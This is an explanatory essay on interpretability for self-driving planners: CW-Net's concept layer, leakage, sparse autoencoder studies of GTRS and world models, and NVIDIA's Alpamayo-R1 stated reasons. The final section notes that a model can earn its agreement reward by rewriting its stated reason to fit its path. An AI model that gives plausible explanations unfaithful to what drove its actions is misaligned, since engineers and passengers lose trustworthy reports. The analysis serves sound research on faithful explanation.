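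In a third case, involving parked cars, the researchers used a parallel version of CW-Net, which keeps the original scorer and places the concept classifier beside it. The concepts on the display therefore play no part in choosing the path, so the case cannot support the claim that CW-Net's concepts cause the driving. The display may still have been informative, since the classifier takes the planner's internal numbers as input. Kenny and colleagues also dropped a fourth case, and three selected cases provide little evidence of how often the display would help.

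Accounts differ on where the tests took place. According to the preprint, they were on a closed course or private lot, and MIT News mentions only a private track. Tomov writes that the team collected data both on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The discrepancy may arise because the researchers used scenes from Las Vegas roads in a separate online study. Both detailed cases came from staged encounters, which the team could repeat to find a cause but which are a poor guide to how the display performs in ordinary traffic.

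The planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls notable gaps. Most of the paper's authors, including Motional's chief executive, work for Motional, which has an interest in showing that its software can be explained. Broderick (2026) reports in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that by December 2026 Motional was carrying Uber passengers there in fully driverless cars. These cars have no safety driver to read a display and slow down, so the explanations would mostly help engineers.

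### What 120 people learned from the display

The online study of 120 people tested whether the explanations would also help those without a safety driver's experience. The researchers measured how strongly participants agreed with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour that a driver might form by watching it. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. MIT News reports that the explanations also made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

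This is evidence that the display can correct a false belief. It is weaker evidence that the display is faithful, because a plausible but wrong explanation can also change people's minds. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing another group incorrect concepts, presented just as confidently. If that group gave up the mistaken belief just as readily, the study would have measured only how persuasive the display is.

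### How often the concepts match the road

In the preprint, the concept classifier had an accuracy of 54 per cent, a precision of 23 per cent (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 77 per cent (the share of real occurrences it caught). If one concept had these three figures, it would be present in about 164 of every 1,000 scenes. The classifier would flag it in 549 scenes, correctly in 126 of them, and miss the other 38 real occurrences. A program that always answered "absent" would be right 84 per cent of the time, but it would be useless as an explanation.

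These numbers fit badly with MIT News' statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But they are weaker evidence against CW-Net than they seem, because the labels describe the road and the display is supposed to describe the planner. If the planner treats an empty stretch of road as though a vehicle were standing there, a faithful display should show a stopped vehicle, but the evaluation would count that as an error.

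The low precision still makes the phantom stop harder to interpret. When the classifier detects a stopped vehicle on an empty road, the planner's earlier layers may represent something like a stopped vehicle, or the unit may be responding to shadows, low speeds or something nobody has thought of. Engineers could find out by varying the scene and recording what raises the unit's value. The name "approaching stopped vehicle" is reasonable if the value rises for trailers, skips and parked vans, but wrong if it also rises for wet patches of road, even though the unit does affect the driving.

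The absence of a concept is similarly ambiguous. The classifier can detect a cyclist only if the frozen layers have kept some information about one. If "close to cyclist" stays low, that information may be missing, or it may be present in a form the classifier has not learned to use. The later analysis of the braking settled which was the case for one cyclist.

### A unit can carry more than its name

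Surprisingly, a planner with such unreliable concepts can drive almost as well as the original. The new scorer may have learned to compensate for the classifier's errors by giving little weight to a concept that the classifier detects too often. A less welcome possibility is that the concept values contain information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose the red-light unit has a value of 0.91 on dry roads and 0.97 on wet ones. The display correctly shows "red light" both times, but the scorer can respond to the difference and brake earlier in the wet. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to training, which requires that the concept be recoverable from the unit but doesn't prevent the unit from encoding other information. They point out that, in the worst case,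 a unit could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed the effect with an artificial task. Their networks had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and to answer yes if at least one of them was present. When a network learns the concepts and the task together, training minimises

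λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the task),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at 1, the values for the first concept already carried traces of the second concept and of the final answer. With λ at 0.01, they resembled the final answer more than the concept they were named after.

To measure leakage, researchers compare what the unit reveals about the task with what the true concept reveals. In the notation of information theory, there is task leakage if

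I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the unit's value, Y is the task's correct answer, and I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If knowing whether a light is red gives 0.4 bits about whether the car should stop, and the unit's value gives 0.6 bits, then 0.2 bits have leaked in.

If each of CW-Net's units carries only information about the concept it is named for, then a list of human concepts is enough to reproduce most of what this planner does. That would be strong evidence against the view that such software is unexplainable in principle. If the units also carry other information (leakage), the near-identical driving shows only that enough information passes through the concept layer, in whatever form. Training the new part to copy the old planner creates a risk of leakage, because any extra information that helps with the copying reduces the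 error.

One way to reduce leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the scorer receives it. Parisini and colleagues note that this makes leakage impossible if the model also learns its concepts separately from the task. Almudévar and colleagues propose a gentler approach, adding a training term that penalises a unit for holding information unrelated to its concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers are too eager to remove leakage. In practice, the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. A model that classifies animals without the concept "scales" will either make more mistakes on reptiles or get the missing information in some other way. In experiments on bird photographs, performance fell most for models with little leakage when Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the list. On this view, some leakage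 is benign, provided that the model still improves when people correct its concepts. The paper proposes training models to perform well even when people have set every concept by hand.

City streets are a clear case where a planner's list of concepts is incomplete. A planner might have units for pedestrians and cyclists but none for a ball rolling out from between two parked cars. Rounding its concepts could make it drive worse just when a child is about to follow the ball. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is a good reason to accept some leakage in a planner that has to be safe. The argument is weaker for the passenger, who wants to know what caused the car's decision and will get an incomplete answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its predictions either. But that model would at least have used only the listed concepts to make its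 decision.

Engineers can test for harmful leakage without decoding what has leaked. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that replaces a model's predicted concept values with the true ones. If the model relies on what its concepts mean, its predictions should improve. At the phantom stop, an engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and run the planner again. If the best path then continued past the spot, the unit's value was necessary for the stop. Repeating the correction in thousands of scenes would show whether true values also improve the driving, which matters more than success in any single scene.

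### What causal faithfulness covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions", and that this gives certain guarantees about its explanations. Tomov contrasts it with systems that produce plausible sentences after the fact. They are right about the last step, because when the scorer receives only the concept values, those values determine the choice among the candidates. Analysis after training cannot give the same assurance about a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found.

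The guarantee covers the concept values but not their names, and it applies only to the late part of the computation. The frozen layers do most of the processing that turns sensor data into a summary of the scene, and they remain as opaque as they were before the wrapping. CW-Net could reveal that the car stopped for a vehicle that was not there, which is more than the safety driver knew, but an engineer would need other tools to find out what produced the phantom vehicle. If an earlier part of the software generates the candidate paths, the concepts also do not explain why the planner considered those paths and not others. In the cyclist case, a separate system overrode the planner, so even a perfect account of the planner's choice would not have explained why the car stopped.

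CW-Net's wrapped planner is also a copy of the original. This hardly matters if the copy drives the car, because the passenger wants to know about the software that is driving. It matters if engineers use the copy to explain the original's decisions, because the two agree on average but may differ on a particular stop. The parallel version avoids this problem by leaving the original in charge, but the concepts it displays do not control the original's decisions.

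The method can still help engineers understand the original planner. When the original and the copy brake at the same place, and setting one concept to zero makes the copy drive on, engineers can hypothesize that the original brakes for the same reason. They can test this by editing the scene, as they would at the empty junction.

### Networks small enough to audit

An older approach is to make the decision-making part of the network small enough for people to follow every unit. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues presented a steering network whose control section had 19 neurons and 253 connections. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which shows a surprising range of behaviour with very few nerve cells, inspired the design. A convolutional network extracted 32 numbers from the camera image, and the 19 neurons used them to produce a steering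 command.

The researchers trained both parts together on many hours of human driving around Boston and tested the result on a real car. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from one of the institutes involved, reports that the network focused on the kerb and the horizon and handled noisy images better than larger networks did. Hasani says there that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that this is impossible for larger deep-learning models.

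The 19 neurons were only part of the network, which had about 75,000 adjustable numbers. Most of these must have been in the convolutional part, since 253 connections cannot account for many. An engineer could trace a turn of the wheel back through the control neurons to a handful of the 32 inputs, but the inputs had no names, so the engineer would still have to work out what each one responded to. CW-Net has the same weakness, because an unexplained network supplies the inputs to its readable last stage, but it is at least designed to name each input.

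A follow-up, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), describes the behaviour of individual neurons in small driving networks as logical rules. The rules for one neuron in a camera-based driving task divide all situations into five groups, using only thresholds on the car's speed and steering angle. A person can check these rules in a minute, and the optimists hope to extract similar ones from large planners. But Lechner and colleagues' network had a much easier task, because it only kept a car in its lane and did not have to decide who goes first at a junction. Its success does not show that 19 neurons, or even 1,900, would be enough for city driving.

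### The companies' arguments over structure

Developers of commercial systems also argue about structure, usually with safety in mind. Waymo (2026) warns that networks that turn raw pixels directly into steering commands risk "black box failures", and calls its own independent checking layer non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button.

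Waymo does not reject end-to-end training, but its networks pass along readable object data with their embeddings, and Waymo uses that data to validate the car's plans and run realistic simulations. Information can also reach the decision without passing through that data, whereas in CW-Net it must pass through the units in the concept layer. The layer that checks Waymo's plans is also AI-based, so an engineer who asks why it rejected a path may again face a network that is hard to explain, though a smaller one.

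Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, relies more on explicit rules, an approach it calls "Verifiable AI". It argues that driving has an advantage over language because the traffic code sets clear requirements for every driver, which Aurora calls invariants. According to Aurora's *AI Alignment*, one part of the system proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and another part ranks them. Aurora's *AI Transparency* adds that engineers can verify a transparent system efficiently. The company concedes that the traffic code does not settle questions such as how sharply to slow down after another driver cuts in. It also predicts that systems sold as end-to-end will not be end-to-end in practice. The safety map in Wayve's system and the rules in Waymo's are early support for that prediction.

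The case against structure is that people cannot list everything that matters. People on both sides of the debate make this argument: Tesla's Elluswamy about human values, and Waymo's Dolgov about the variables that pass between modules. Espinosa Zarlenga raises the same difficulty about concept lists. GM similarly says that modular designs extend poorly to new situations, while a pure end-to-end model has no information bottleneck and improves with more data. Mobileye, like GM, wants a compromise with separate layers. Wayve's Kendall, on the end-to-end side, says that better tools have made these networks much less mysterious, which would make a bottleneck unnecessary.

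CW-Net is one of the few pieces of evidence here that isn't just marketing, and it suggests that a bottleneck of named concepts can leave driving performance almost unchanged. But its frozen layers had already learned to drive without the bottleneck. A planner that had to learn through named concepts from the start might drive worse, and if it did so only in rare events, its average score would barely change.

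The companies that favour structure mostly want to verify what the car does, which is easier than explaining it. At the empty junction, a checking layer would have detected no fault in the stop, and the passenger would still not know about the neon sign.

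## Whether the features found in planners cause the driving, and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder can mislead engineers about a planner in two ways. Its features may be active in the right scenes but have little effect on the driving, and it may leave out something that does affect it. In the one-camera planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, a few features reliably controlled the braking, but the scenes that activated a feature were usually a poor guide to what it did. Two other studies from 2026 measured how changing features inside a planner affected driving scores and simulated crashes.

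### Tracing features to separate scores

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard, July 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to two research planners, GTRS and iPad. Both planners score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. iPad predicts one overall score for each candidate, while GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the score, such as making progress, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights. The autoencoder takes the list of numbers that describes each candidate just before the heads score it and rewrites that list as a set of features, so engineers can see which features affect which head.

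Motzkus and Bernhard did this in three steps.

1. For every feature and head, they took the difference between the feature's value and its average, and multiplied it by how fast the score changes as the feature changes. If a feature has a value of 3 and an average of 1, and the score rises by 0.02 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.04.
2. They took the features with the largest estimates, set each one to its average, and recalculated the score. This gives the actual effect, which can differ from the estimate because the score need not change at a steady rate.
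3. For each head, they discarded the features whose effect was small compared with the strongest.

The second step is a feature intervention, so the remaining links are causal, meaning that changing the feature changes the score. The researchers examined a group of features that are active when a car is ahead, using the ten scenes in which each feature was strongest. These features affected every head. On paths that would hit the car in front, they had a much larger effect on the collision scores, as engineers would hope.

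A more worrying link was that feature 58, which responds to a car ahead, also affected the traffic-light score. A car close in front often means a queue at a junction, and the planner seems to have learned this association from its training data. Motzkus and Bernhard criticise the link as a correlation without a causal basis, since a car in front does not turn a light red. Inside the planner, however, the feature does cause the score to change. The link might help when a lorry hides the light and do harm when the planner's own car is first in the queue. Their test could not show how much harm it does, because the planner already scored 0.9987 out of 1 on traffic lights.

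The most active features do not always favour the chosen path. In one scene, the planner chose to go straight even though a strongly active feature for yellow road markings at left turns lowered the score for that path. A high traffic-light score is also hard to explain by pointing to something in the image, because GTRS gives its highest score when there is no traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners should predict violations instead, so that a high score would correspond to something in the scene.

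Their simplest finding was that removing the rear-facing camera's image from iPad's input did not change the features. They also found no measurable connection between that camera and the planner's output. At least in scenes like the ones they used, nothing visible only to the rear camera explains what iPad does. Engineers could have found this without an autoencoder by comparing the planned paths with and without the camera.

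### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features permanently to zero. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and also affected several heads. The table gives the results on NAVSIM, a collection of recorded driving scenes with a scoring program.

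| Part of the score | With the autoencoder | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |

The altered planner also beat the original planner, which had no autoencoder and an overall score of 0.524. Together, the three features clearly affect the driving. But this doesn't show that anyone understood them, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the scores. Someone could do the same with three features that didn't represent anything a person could name.

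Motzkus and Bernhard also report no separate set of scenes for choosing the features, so some of the gain may be specific to the scenes they tested. They report no comparison with removing features at random either. The autoencoder's 256 features can form about 2.8 million sets of three, and removing even a hundred of these sets, chosen at random, would show whether a gain of 0.096 is unusual.

The car may just have become more cautious. Its progress fell by about 16 per cent, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative. A car that covers less ground in a few seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, so caution alone could explain the improvements in its other scores. Engineers could check by giving progress less weight in the original planner until its progress score also fell to 0.538. If the other scores rose just as much, removing the features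 would be an indirect way of slowing the car down.

### What 99.5 per cent leaves out

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance it explains. If x is the planner's list of numbers and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, then

variance explained = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x).

A value of 1 means that the reconstruction is perfect. Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 autoencoders on GTRS, replaced the planner's own numbers with each autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and measured how well the planner drove. The table shows some of the results. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the largest scores. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains smaller autoencoders that must also work by themselves. In an archetypal autoencoder, every feature's direction must be a weighted average of real examples.

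| Autoencoder | Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| TopK (the one they chose) | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 99.6% | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.151 |
| None | – | – | 100% | 0.524 |

The planner drove badly with very poor reconstructions. Among the good ones, variance explained did not reliably predict driving quality. The planner drove worse with the reconstruction that explained 99.5 per cent than with the one that explained 99.2 per cent, and with the latter it drove better than the original planner, with no features removed. Changing the size of a TopK autoencoder together with the number of features active at once moved the driving score by as much as 0.134, more than the gain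 from removing the three features. Part of that gain could therefore come from disturbing the planner's numbers in a way that happens to suit this test.

Although another version drove better, Motzkus and Bernhard preferred the 256-feature one because its features matched the car's speed, acceleration and route instruction more closely. In larger autoencoders, this information was spread over more features.

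Even if an autoencoder leaves less than one per cent of the variance unexplained, that remainder can matter, because variance is an average over many scenes. Take a planner's query of 384 numbers, each with a variance of 1, for a total of 384. Suppose a red reflection adds a vector of length 10 to the query, about half the query's usual length, but only in one frame in a thousand. The reflection then contributes a variance of about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or less than 0.03 per cent of the total. An autoencoder could miss it entirely and still explain more than 99.9 per cent of the variance. Engineers using that autoencoder would then have no feature for what stopped the car at the empty junction.

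### What dictionaries capture in driving world models

Tao and colleagues (November 2026) studied three driving world models, which both predict how a scene will develop and choose what the car should do. They took activity from three layers of each model and compared seven ways of breaking it down into features. Some were sparse autoencoders, in which each feature is a single direction. Others used blocks of four directions, on the theory that a visual concept such as a car takes more than one number to describe. Their own method, spatialBSF, also lets a block contribute to neighbouring parts of the picture, since something like a road covers many parts.

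The table gives averages over the nine layers for six of the methods. The last column combines eleven tests on labelled scenes into a score where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Variance explained | Variance of changes over time explained | Score on labelled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.0% | 44.3% | 0.540 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 66.8% | 43.3% | 0.567 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 63.8% | 40.0% | 0.537 |
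| Plain blocks | 75.1% | 56.6% | 0.577 |
| Blocks with perpendicular directions | 74.4% | 56.0% | 0.587 |
| spatialBSF | 75.5% | 56.1% | 0.589 |

Even the best method failed to explain about a quarter of the activity and more than two-fifths of its changes from one moment to the next. The task was harder than the one for GTRS, so the much better figure of 99.5 per cent there is not directly comparable. The GTRS autoencoder could use 64 features to describe each list of numbers, and those lists were much shorter than the 3,072 numbers at each position in two of the world models. The block methods also had an advantage over the autoencoders, because 64 active blocks contain 256 numbers and 64 active features contain only 64.

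Here too, better reconstruction did not guarantee more meaningful features. The Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed the activity less accurately than the ordinary one but did better on the labelled scenes. The scenes were 300 camera pictures in which software had marked roads, vehicles and traffic lights, mostly automatically. For each kind of object, the researchers chose the feature or block that best matched its position in 232 of the pictures and tested it on 66 others.

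They scored the match with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the area correctly marked, FP the area wrongly marked and FN the area missed. In a version of spatialBSF trained on 800 scenes, the best single block scored 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars and 0.05 for traffic lights. A block that marked all 100 pixels of a light along with 3,800 others would score 0.05. Small lights are hard to locate on the models' coarse grids, so some of this failure says little about what the models represent.

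Using all the blocks together, the researchers could tell whether a car was moving with 80 per cent accuracy and whether a light was red or green with 66 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary autoencoders and their variants averaged about 80 per cent on red and green in the middle layer of two models. Either the models barely represent the colour of a light in some layers, or the dictionaries (the sets of features or blocks) fail to capture it. An engineer could find out which by trying to read the colour from the original activity. If that worked much better, the dictionaries would be leaving out information that the model contains.

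### Two crashes that interventions prevented

Tao and colleagues also looked for interventions to prevent crashes. They started with plans that led to at-fault collisions in simulation and used the labelled scenes to shortlist blocks associated with cars or roads. They then added or removed part of a block's contribution, leaving the rest of the model's activity as it was. This avoids a problem with the GTRS experiment, in which replacing the planner's numbers with a reconstruction had already changed the driving.

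In the first of the two main cases, the SimWAM model planned a path that would have hit a box truck. The researchers added activity along one direction in a block that responds to the rear of cars. The car then approached about half a second later and missed the truck. In the second case, the planned path would have hit a UPS truck. Removing a block associated with the road made the car slow down and take a different line past it. Both interventions worked in three runs with different random noise, and each time the car also passed checks on its position, direction, comfort and time to collision.

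The researchers had a good control for the box truck, since three random directions within the same block all failed to prevent the crash. But they had chosen the successful direction partly because it slowed the car in another scene. It also worked when they applied it away from the truck, so it may slow the car in general rather than make the model take more account of the truck. For the UPS truck, one of three random changes to the block also prevented the crash. Removing the block's contribution only near the truck failed to prevent it, as did removing the contribution only everywhere else.

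The addition in the first case was more than ten times the size of the layer's original activity. In the second, the contribution that the researchers removed was about 2.5 times the size of the whole, which is possible only if other parts were cancelling most of that contribution. This makes it harder to treat the block as a separate ingredient of the decision, because its effect depends on those other parts.

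The two cases also came from a long search. Tao and colleagues examined 16 crashes in two models, trying different blocks, strengths, directions and combinations on each. For 15 of them, they found an intervention that avoided an at-fault collision, but only 11 of these interventions worked in all three runs, and six also passed every other check each time. All 16 scenes came from the data used to develop the method. Each test covered a single four-second plan, and the other vehicles didn't react. Nobody yet knows how the same interventions would affect ordinary driving, where one that acts as a general brake could cause new problems.

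### Features without a trained network

Researchers who work on language models have raised more general doubts about sparse autoencoders. One way to test these tools is to apply them to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced language models' weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the result. They had another model describe each feature and measured how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network can preserve patterns in its input, so an untrained planner might also have a feature that someone could reasonably call "red patch".

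In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers need better measures and routine comparisons with random networks, and they accept that some features reflect what a model has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead, starting each feature in a random direction and letting it move only slightly during training. On a test of whether changing features could alter one fact in a language model without affecting others, this version scored 0.73 and a normal autoencoder 0.72. With tens of thousands of directions available, some combination will often do what a researcher wants. So if changing features changes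 a planner's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the features are real parts of the planner, especially after a search like the one for crash-preventing blocks.

The comparison is a little less damaging than it sounds, because a direction could move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

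Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many an autoencoder found. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth, TopK, which was the type used on GTRS and the one-camera planner, recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders missed mostly the rare features, which is a serious weakness in driving, where engineers most need explanations of unusual events. The researchers say they are criticising how people evaluate autoencoders, not passing judgement on the method itself.

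### Different features from each training run

If an autoencoder found a network's true parts, training it twice should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as a list of what the network truly uses.

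Part of the problem may be too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder, and with 50 million, 29 per cent did. Reconstruction was already good at the smaller sizes, even though the features were still changing. Gagvani and colleagues used about 416,000 frames, but they had only 384 features to learn, so they had more examples per feature than the smallest of these runs and fewer than the 50-million-token run.

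Supporters can reply that the features that change between runs matter least. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Removing features that almost never reappeared did little harm to the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more harm.

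Even when individual features changed from run to run, different autoencoders covered the same region of a network's activity, but with different directions. Similarly, two maps of the same town can have grids at different angles and so give the same house different coordinates. This illustrates the earlier point that several descriptions can fit a network equally well. It is also a reason to use blocks, as Tao and colleagues did, and treat the whole region as one unit. However, they trained each dictionary with a single random seed, so their results do not show whether blocks are more stable.

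*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to training that also makes features agree better between runs. It attributes the reported stability of archetypal autoencoders to their starting from the same weights. This is another reason for caution about these autoencoders, which also did badly on GTRS.

The reply based on GPT-2 is weaker for cars than for chatbots. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the average effect of removing features across ordinary text, and rare effects contribute little to an average, even when they are important, just as they contribute little to variance. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. A feature for red reflections in shop windows would probably be one of the unstable ones.

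### Simpler tools that do as well

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised in ways absent from the training data. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse than linear probes. A linear probe is a single direction fitted to labelled examples, such as scenes with and without a red light. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting misleading patterns in data.

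Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed about what such results show. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better classifier than a probe, so the failure is not good evidence that the features are wrong. He was happy to regard autoencoders as a fancy way of sorting a model's activity into clusters loosely linked to its mechanisms. But he thought people who had hoped for a complete and exact list of a model's concepts had reason to change their minds.

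Engineers can fit a probe only for something they have thought of and have labelled examples of. This limits probes at the empty junction, because nobody labels driving scenes for neon signs in windows. An autoencoder needs no labels, so engineers might use one to find a possible cause that nobody had considered. Smith and colleagues had some success using autoencoder features to find misleading patterns in their own training data. Engineers can test a possible cause by editing the picture, so a feature can be useful even if it is not a true part of the network.

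### The case against taking networks apart

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) think the whole approach is mistaken. Their essay for AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce a model with terabytes of weights to a paragraph a person could grasp. If someone could, they say, the model need not have been so large. They also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

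Like the earlier arguments from complexity, these arguments work best against complete explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and that a shorter description loses these situations first. The results on artificial data with 3,200 features support this, since the autoencoders mostly missed the rare features.

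Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the returns from more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite a method for highlighting the important parts of an image, which gave nearly the same pictures after researchers set parts of the network to random values. They also cite a unit in a language model that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on different text. Their essay appeared in May 2025, before the studies of GTRS and the driving world models. Those studies have produced a few specific findings about planners, such as the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score, but no reliable account of how a planner makes its decisions.

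Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside networks, but they prefer to start from a concept such as honesty and look for a corresponding pattern of activity across many units, which researchers can then strengthen or suppress. This is closer to what autoencoders do than their criticism suggests, because an autoencoder's feature is also a pattern across many units. The main difference is that in their method a person chooses the concept in advance. At the empty junction, engineers could use this method to check whether the planner's activity resembled its usual response to a red light. They would still have to search the picture for whatever had caused it.

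## Whether a car that states its reasons has explained itself

Engineers would have less need to search a planner for features if it could accurately report its own reasons. Vision-language-action models seem to offer this, because they generate a sentence such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead" with each path they plan. The sentence may describe what produced the path, or it may only be what an observer would expect to read.

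Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023), an early model of this kind, commented on driving in ordinary language, and LINGO-2 (2024) also drove the car. Wayve's researchers also published LingoQA, a set of questions about road scenes that other developers now use. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that the language model inside its planner scored 66.2 per cent on these questions, compared with 59.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4V. A good score shows that a model can describe a road correctly, but not that the description affects the driving.

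### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

NVIDIA's model goes from camera pictures to a path in four steps.

1. An encoder turns pictures from two front cameras, together with the car's recent motion, into tokens.
2. A language model reads these and writes a reason of about 40 tokens, one at a time.
3. A second network, called the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature for a tenth of a second. Throughout, the action expert can use what the language model computed for the pictures, the motion and the reason.
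4. A motion formula converts the pairs into a trajectory.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, and writing the reason takes 70 of them.

The model first samples a reason based on the pictures and recent motion. The action expert then samples a path based on the reason and those same inputs. The path can depend on the reason but doesn't have to, because the action expert also receives the pictures and motion directly. If it ignored the reason, the text would have no effect on the car. A concept layer differs because the decision must pass through it.

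A car's stated reason may shape its action, the action may shape the reason, or both may come separately from the same input. Researchers can tell which is happening by changing the reason or the action and checking whether the other changes too.

| Relation | If only the reason changes | If only the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| The reason shapes the action | The action changes | The reason stays the same |
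| The action shapes the reason | The action stays the same | The reason changes |
| Both come separately from the input | The action stays the same | The reason stays the same |

Alpamayo-R1 writes its reason before it finishes the path, so the finished path cannot shape the reason. But the language model's internal activity might already favour braking before the model writes a word, and that activity could shape both the reason and the path.

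### Training a model to match its words to its driving

NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with reasons attached. Human annotators wrote some of the reasons, and AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote others. An annotator watches the two seconds before a decision and lists whatever could have influenced it, and only then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did. This prevents the annotator from citing events that the driver could not yet have seen. The reasons are still an observer's guesses about someone else's driving. A model that imitates them learns to write what an observer would find convincing, which need not match what happens inside the model.

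Training on reasons improved the driving. In difficult scenes, the best of the model's six paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on paths alone. But the gain may come from what the network learned during training rather than from the reasons it writes while driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that a faster model may keep the better driving but lose the faithfulness of the reasoning.

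NVIDIA added reinforcement learning to tie the model's reasons to its actions. In this method, a model practises and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A program converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and identifies the manoeuvres described in the model's sentence. The reward is 1 if the two sets of manoeuvres match in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* gives results for a small version with half a billion weights.

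| Training | Distance from human's path | Quality of reason (0 to 5) | Agreement of reason and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| With a reward for good reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| With a further reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| With a further reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 |

The rise from 0.62 to 0.85 is substantial, but the program checks only what the car does, not why. At the empty junction, "slowing because of a restricted view to the left" would earn the full reward, because the car did slow down. A model can also earn the reward by changing its sentence to match its path.

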